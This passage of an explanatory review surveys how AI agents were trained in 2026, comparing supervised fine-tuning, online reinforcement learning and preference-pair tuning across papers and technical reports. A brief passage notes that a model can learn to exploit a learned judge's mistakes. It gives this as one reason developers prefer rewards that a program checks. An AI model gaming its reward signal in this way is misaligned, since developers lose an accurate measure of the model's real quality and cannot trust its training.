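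One explanation is that a success on the tenth turn earned the same reward as one on the second, so the agent lost no reward by writing a weak first program and fixing it later. Zhu and colleagues changed this by giving each training task a random limit, from 10% to 100% of the usual turns, and telling the agent how many remained. On DeepCoder-MT, the 4-billion-parameter model then solved 38.1% of tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. Online training improves the return under training conditions, which may differ from the conditions of use.

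A further test used Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions probabilities not much lower than its own. However, the text of a complete successful run by the trained model was about e^228 times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. Some of this difference may come from the wording of the reasoning. Even so, preference pairs collected from the base model could contain many of the individual steps but would almost never contain such a run.

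### The case for supervision on long tasks

Step-by-step examples can help when success is too rare to learn from. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove this for a simple task. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a program's check of the answer.)

The model receives a starting state and a list of L operations. It must apply them in order and write down the state after each one. It can already carry out any single operation, but it doesn't know which operation belongs to which step. With outcome rewards, it earns 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise, whereas SFT shows it the correct state after every step.

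Let d be the number of possible states. The main results are:

- Outcome rewards are enough to learn tasks up to a fixed length, C.
- On tasks longer than 2C, a model near its starting point succeeds only about once in d attempts, no better than chance. The gradient shrinks exponentially with L, so training stalls.
- SFT learns tasks up to a length that grows as a power of log d, in a number of updates that is polynomial in d.

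A rough calculation shows why outcome rewards fail. If the model chose one of ten listed operations at random at each of ten steps, it would get every step right once in 10 billion attempts. With 1,000 possible states, it would reach the right final state by luck about once in 1,000 attempts. Nearly all its rewards would therefore come from attempts that included wrong steps but happened to end in the right state. SFT corrects each step separately, so it does not need a fully correct attempt.

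The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The model has a single attention layer, the part that selects an operation from the list. This layer initially gives every operation equal weight, and the part that carries out operations is fixed.
- The operations form a particular kind of mathematical group, in which their order matters and a wrong sequence rarely gives the right answer.
- The number of states is very large, and training uses exact average gradients without sampling noise.
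- Each step has one correct result, and SFT always shows it.

The last assumption matters most for agents, because the recorded action is often not the best one, as in the cancellation transcripts.

Huang and colleagues also show that outcome rewards can work on long tasks if training includes easier ones. Progress on short tasks gradually makes slightly longer ones solvable. If each task length is a small multiple of the one before, the model improves fairly steadily. With larger gaps, it stalls for long periods and then improves suddenly. So the theorem supports using SFT to start learning long tasks when no suitable range of easier ones is available, but it does not show that outcome training works only on short tasks.

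Ramos and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a real language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to reason over long documents. Skipping SFT before reinforcement learning gave a worse balance between performance on long and short texts. During reinforcement learning, they replaced the reference policy with a stronger teacher, which gave the model guidance on every token as well as a reward at the end. The complete method raised the score on RULER, a long-document test, from 11.0 to 44.5 at a length of 128,000 tokens. These tasks involve reading and answering, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

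### How developers trained agents in 2026

Most technical reports on agents from 2026 describe both SFT and online reinforcement learning, usually in that order. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on a model for mathematics and search, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning on command lines, software repair, search and other tools. The reinforcement-learning stage uses 16 attempts per task and several agent harnesses, so that the model doesn't overfit to any one harness. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with SFT and an 8-billion-parameter version trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

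Other developers train specialists first and then combine them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each area, such as coding or agent tasks, with SFT and then GRPO. It combined the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used a similar sequence for its Agents-A1 model, described in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), but trained some specialists with further SFT instead of reinforcement learning.

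*K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reverses the usual order by putting SFT after reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the team trained five experts by reinforcement learning, merged their parameters and then used SFT to fix remaining problems, such as unfamiliar harness formats. Imitation still came first, because the model had already been trained on agent trajectories before reinforcement learning began. The final SFT took 8.6 days and reinforcement learning took 4.7.

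Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, shows that SFT can still be the main method. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes anchored SFT on synthetic agent trajectories, starting from a capable open model with 744 billion parameters.

Preference pairs have a smaller role in these reports. The smaller K2-Horizon models (3.7 and 7 billion parameters) had a brief preference stage at the end to stop them from repeating themselves. Xu and colleagues ran SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO to improve the general quality of replies. They left tool-use tasks out of reinforcement learning because the tool servers were too slow, a common difficulty with online training. Tool-use scores rose by about 13 points during the DPO stage, even though the judge did not score the pairs by task success.

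Verma explains that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the outcome, because a test measures correctness directly. A learned judge predicts what people will prefer, and a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly justifies using SFT followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on the grounds that errors in a learned reward could dominate the training signal.

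This is an argument against learned judges, which pairs don't require. A program can label pairs, as in ETO, and Verma suggests using production outcomes as labels. But a team that can run and score many attempts can use all of them in GRPO without turning them into pairs. Pairs are more useful when attempts are slow or expensive, or when quality is a matter of judgement. Verma's production web agent is trained in three stages: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

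These examples may not represent the strongest agents. Xu and colleagues note that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest open models usually come without their data, code or training recipes. Leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish complete recipes, which would include the training data, the order and length of the stages, and the results of leaving a stage out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much preference pairs contribute to these laboratories' agents, or whether the laboratories have found them unnecessary.
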